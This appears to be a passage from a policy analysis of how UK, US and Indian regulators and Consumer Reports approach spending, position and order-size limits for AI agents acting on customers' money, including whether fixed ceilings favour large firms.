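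On 30 October, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together the FCA and the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators, published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) to explain how existing law applies to personal agents. On 16 November, it sent ministers a letter (DRCF, 2026) setting out what the four regulators expect of companies launching such agents. *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026) notes the regulators' complaint that some companies had not approached them early or openly enough.

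The FCA published more detailed expectations a week later in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). As Albu reports, a firm should work out how it will know it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments from agents. A developer whose agent carries out regulated activities, such as payment services or financial advice, can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider.

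The FCA describes a choice for consumers between approving each transaction and letting the agent act within predetermined limits, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). On 30 November the regulator repeated that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026). It also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms and policymakers.

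In the UK, firms and customers currently choose the spending limit, though the Consumer Duty could give the FCA some control over it. If a firm suggested a £5,000 monthly cap for an agent that buys groceries, it would struggle to argue that a £5,000 loss was unforeseeable. But the FCA would probably make that case only after customers had lost money, and enforcement at that stage has a mixed record of making firms careful.

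### US lawmakers have asked, and the SEC has not publicly answered

Seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee put the question of limits directly to the SEC. Their letter of 23 June, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), asks whether the SEC has required or recommended "funding limits, position limits, order-size limits" or approval procedures for customers' agents. These are separate protections:

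- A funding limit caps the money the agent can reach.
- A position limit caps how much of one investment it can hold.
- An order-size limit caps each trade.

Suppose a customer puts $10,000 in an agent's account, with a position limit of 20% and an order-size limit of $500. The agent can put no more than $2,000 into one company, and it needs at least four orders to reach that amount. If that company goes bankrupt, the customer loses $2,000. With a dedicated account but no position limit, the customer could lose all $10,000. The agent could still lose the whole $10,000 across five bad companies, but that is much less likely.

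The members also asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent reduces the broker's duties, and whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress. They urged the SEC to revisit the issues raised by its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive software, which it withdrew in June 2025. They asked for written answers by 31 July, but no reply appears to be public.

The letter includes questions about what limits exist but proposes no figures. The SEC could start by adapting the credit thresholds in its market access rule so that they protect customers too.

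The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation E, is the relevant agency for payments. Neither it nor the federal bank regulators appear to have proposed a cap on what an agent can spend. The regulators are reportedly interested in banks' liability terms, which determine who pays for a loss but don't limit its size. At a June hearing, Rep. Bill Foster expressed concern about whether the law was ready for a payment that "goes off the rails" because of an agent, according to his office.

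Congress may instead approach limits through technical standards. The American Fintech Council's *AFC letter in support of AI Agent Act* describes a draft bill that would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to identify open protocols for agents. A common protocol could let a customer set one cap that works at every bank and broker, though the customer could still set it too high.

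### The Consumer Reports standard

Consumer Reports, the US non-profit that tests products, has tried to define what a good financial agent should do for its user. Consumer Reports' *The Consumer Finance AI Standard* has nine principles:

- security and trust
- privacy and data minimisation
- transparency and accountability
- honesty and non-manipulation
- reliability and operational integrity
- consumer agency and control
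- a duty of loyalty, so that the customer's financial interest comes before the company's
- fairness and non-discrimination
- a "duty of vigor", so that the product actively helps customers use their rights

Each principle in the standard comes with criteria and ways to test them. The principle of control is the closest to a rule about limits, but the duty of loyalty may be more useful for deciding what the default limit should be. A company could test its agent thoroughly, document the results, and still suggest a high limit because it earns more when customers spend more. That default would be hard to reconcile with a duty of loyalty. However, the standard is voluntary, so the companies with the loosest defaults are probably the least likely to adopt it.

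Consumer Reports also surveyed more than 4,000 US adults. About a third were comfortable with an agent moving money between their own accounts to avoid a fee, but only 15% were comfortable with an agent applying for credit on their behalf. That difference makes sense, because a transfer between a customer's own accounts doesn't change their total, while a loan lets the agent lose money the customer never had. A dollar cap treats a $500 transfer to savings and a $500 loan alike, so it would be better to set a separate limit for each type of action and start the borrowing limit at zero.

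### Whether fixed ceilings favour large firms

The financial industry is wary of fixed rules. TheCityUK, a lobby group for UK financial services, reports in *FCA review into the long term impact of AI in retail* that its members disagreed about whether they wanted more AI guidance. Some would welcome non-binding examples, while others warned that clarification must not "harden into de facto prescriptive rules".

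Compliance costs could make a ceiling favour banks over start-ups. A £200,000 system to enforce it would cost £20 per customer for a start-up with 10,000 customers, but only 2p for a bank with 10 million. A ceiling would also favour banks if it applied only to outside agents, since a bank's own software could then move sums that a rival's could not.

The ceiling could also block useful products. An agent limited to ₹15,000 a month, as delegates are under UPI Circle, would need more than four years to move $10,000 of savings to an account that pays more interest. The customer would lose most of that extra interest.

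A regulator can avoid most of these problems by designing the ceiling well. If the customer's bank enforces the ceiling, as with VRPs, the start-up doesn't have to build a system to do it. The regulator can apply the same ceiling to banks' own agents and set a higher one for transfers between a customer's own accounts. It can also require the customer's approval for payments above the ceiling instead of blocking them, as India does for automatic payments.

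Large firms can also benefit when there is no common rule. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* describes a race to define the standards, in which Google's payment protocol and the one from Stripe and OpenAI appeared close together. The Mills Review warns that competing private standards tend to favour established companies, because a small firm has to comply with several of them. A simple public ceiling might be cheaper for a start-up to follow than several sets of private rules or a vague duty that it needs a lawyer to interpret.

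Freezing early designs is a real danger, but regulators can move a ceiling, as India's Reserve Bank did twice in under three years. In 2019 it let companies collect automatic card payments of up to ₹2,000 without fresh authentication. It raised the limit for most payments to ₹5,000 in January 2021 and ₹15,000 in June 2022, and later added the ₹100,000 ceiling for three types of payment.

However, regulators may raise a ceiling because companies and customers find it inconvenient, rather than because the evidence supports a higher one. Blocked payments are easy to count and complain about, while the disasters a ceiling prevents are nearly invisible, so the pressure will mostly be to raise it. The UK lowered its cap on fraud refunds, but there too the firms with the most to lose were pressing for the change.

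Raising the ceiling for a randomly chosen tenth of customers first would make the process more honest. If the higher ceiling cut the number of wanted payments that needed approval from eight a month to three, those running the scheme would see that within weeks. They would learn much less about rare disasters, because even a fairly large trial might not contain one. The regulator would therefore have to judge the worst case by working out how much an agent could lose under the new ceiling and how many customers could afford that loss. The regulator should also be willing to lower the ceiling again, for instance after a model update or a new kind of attack.
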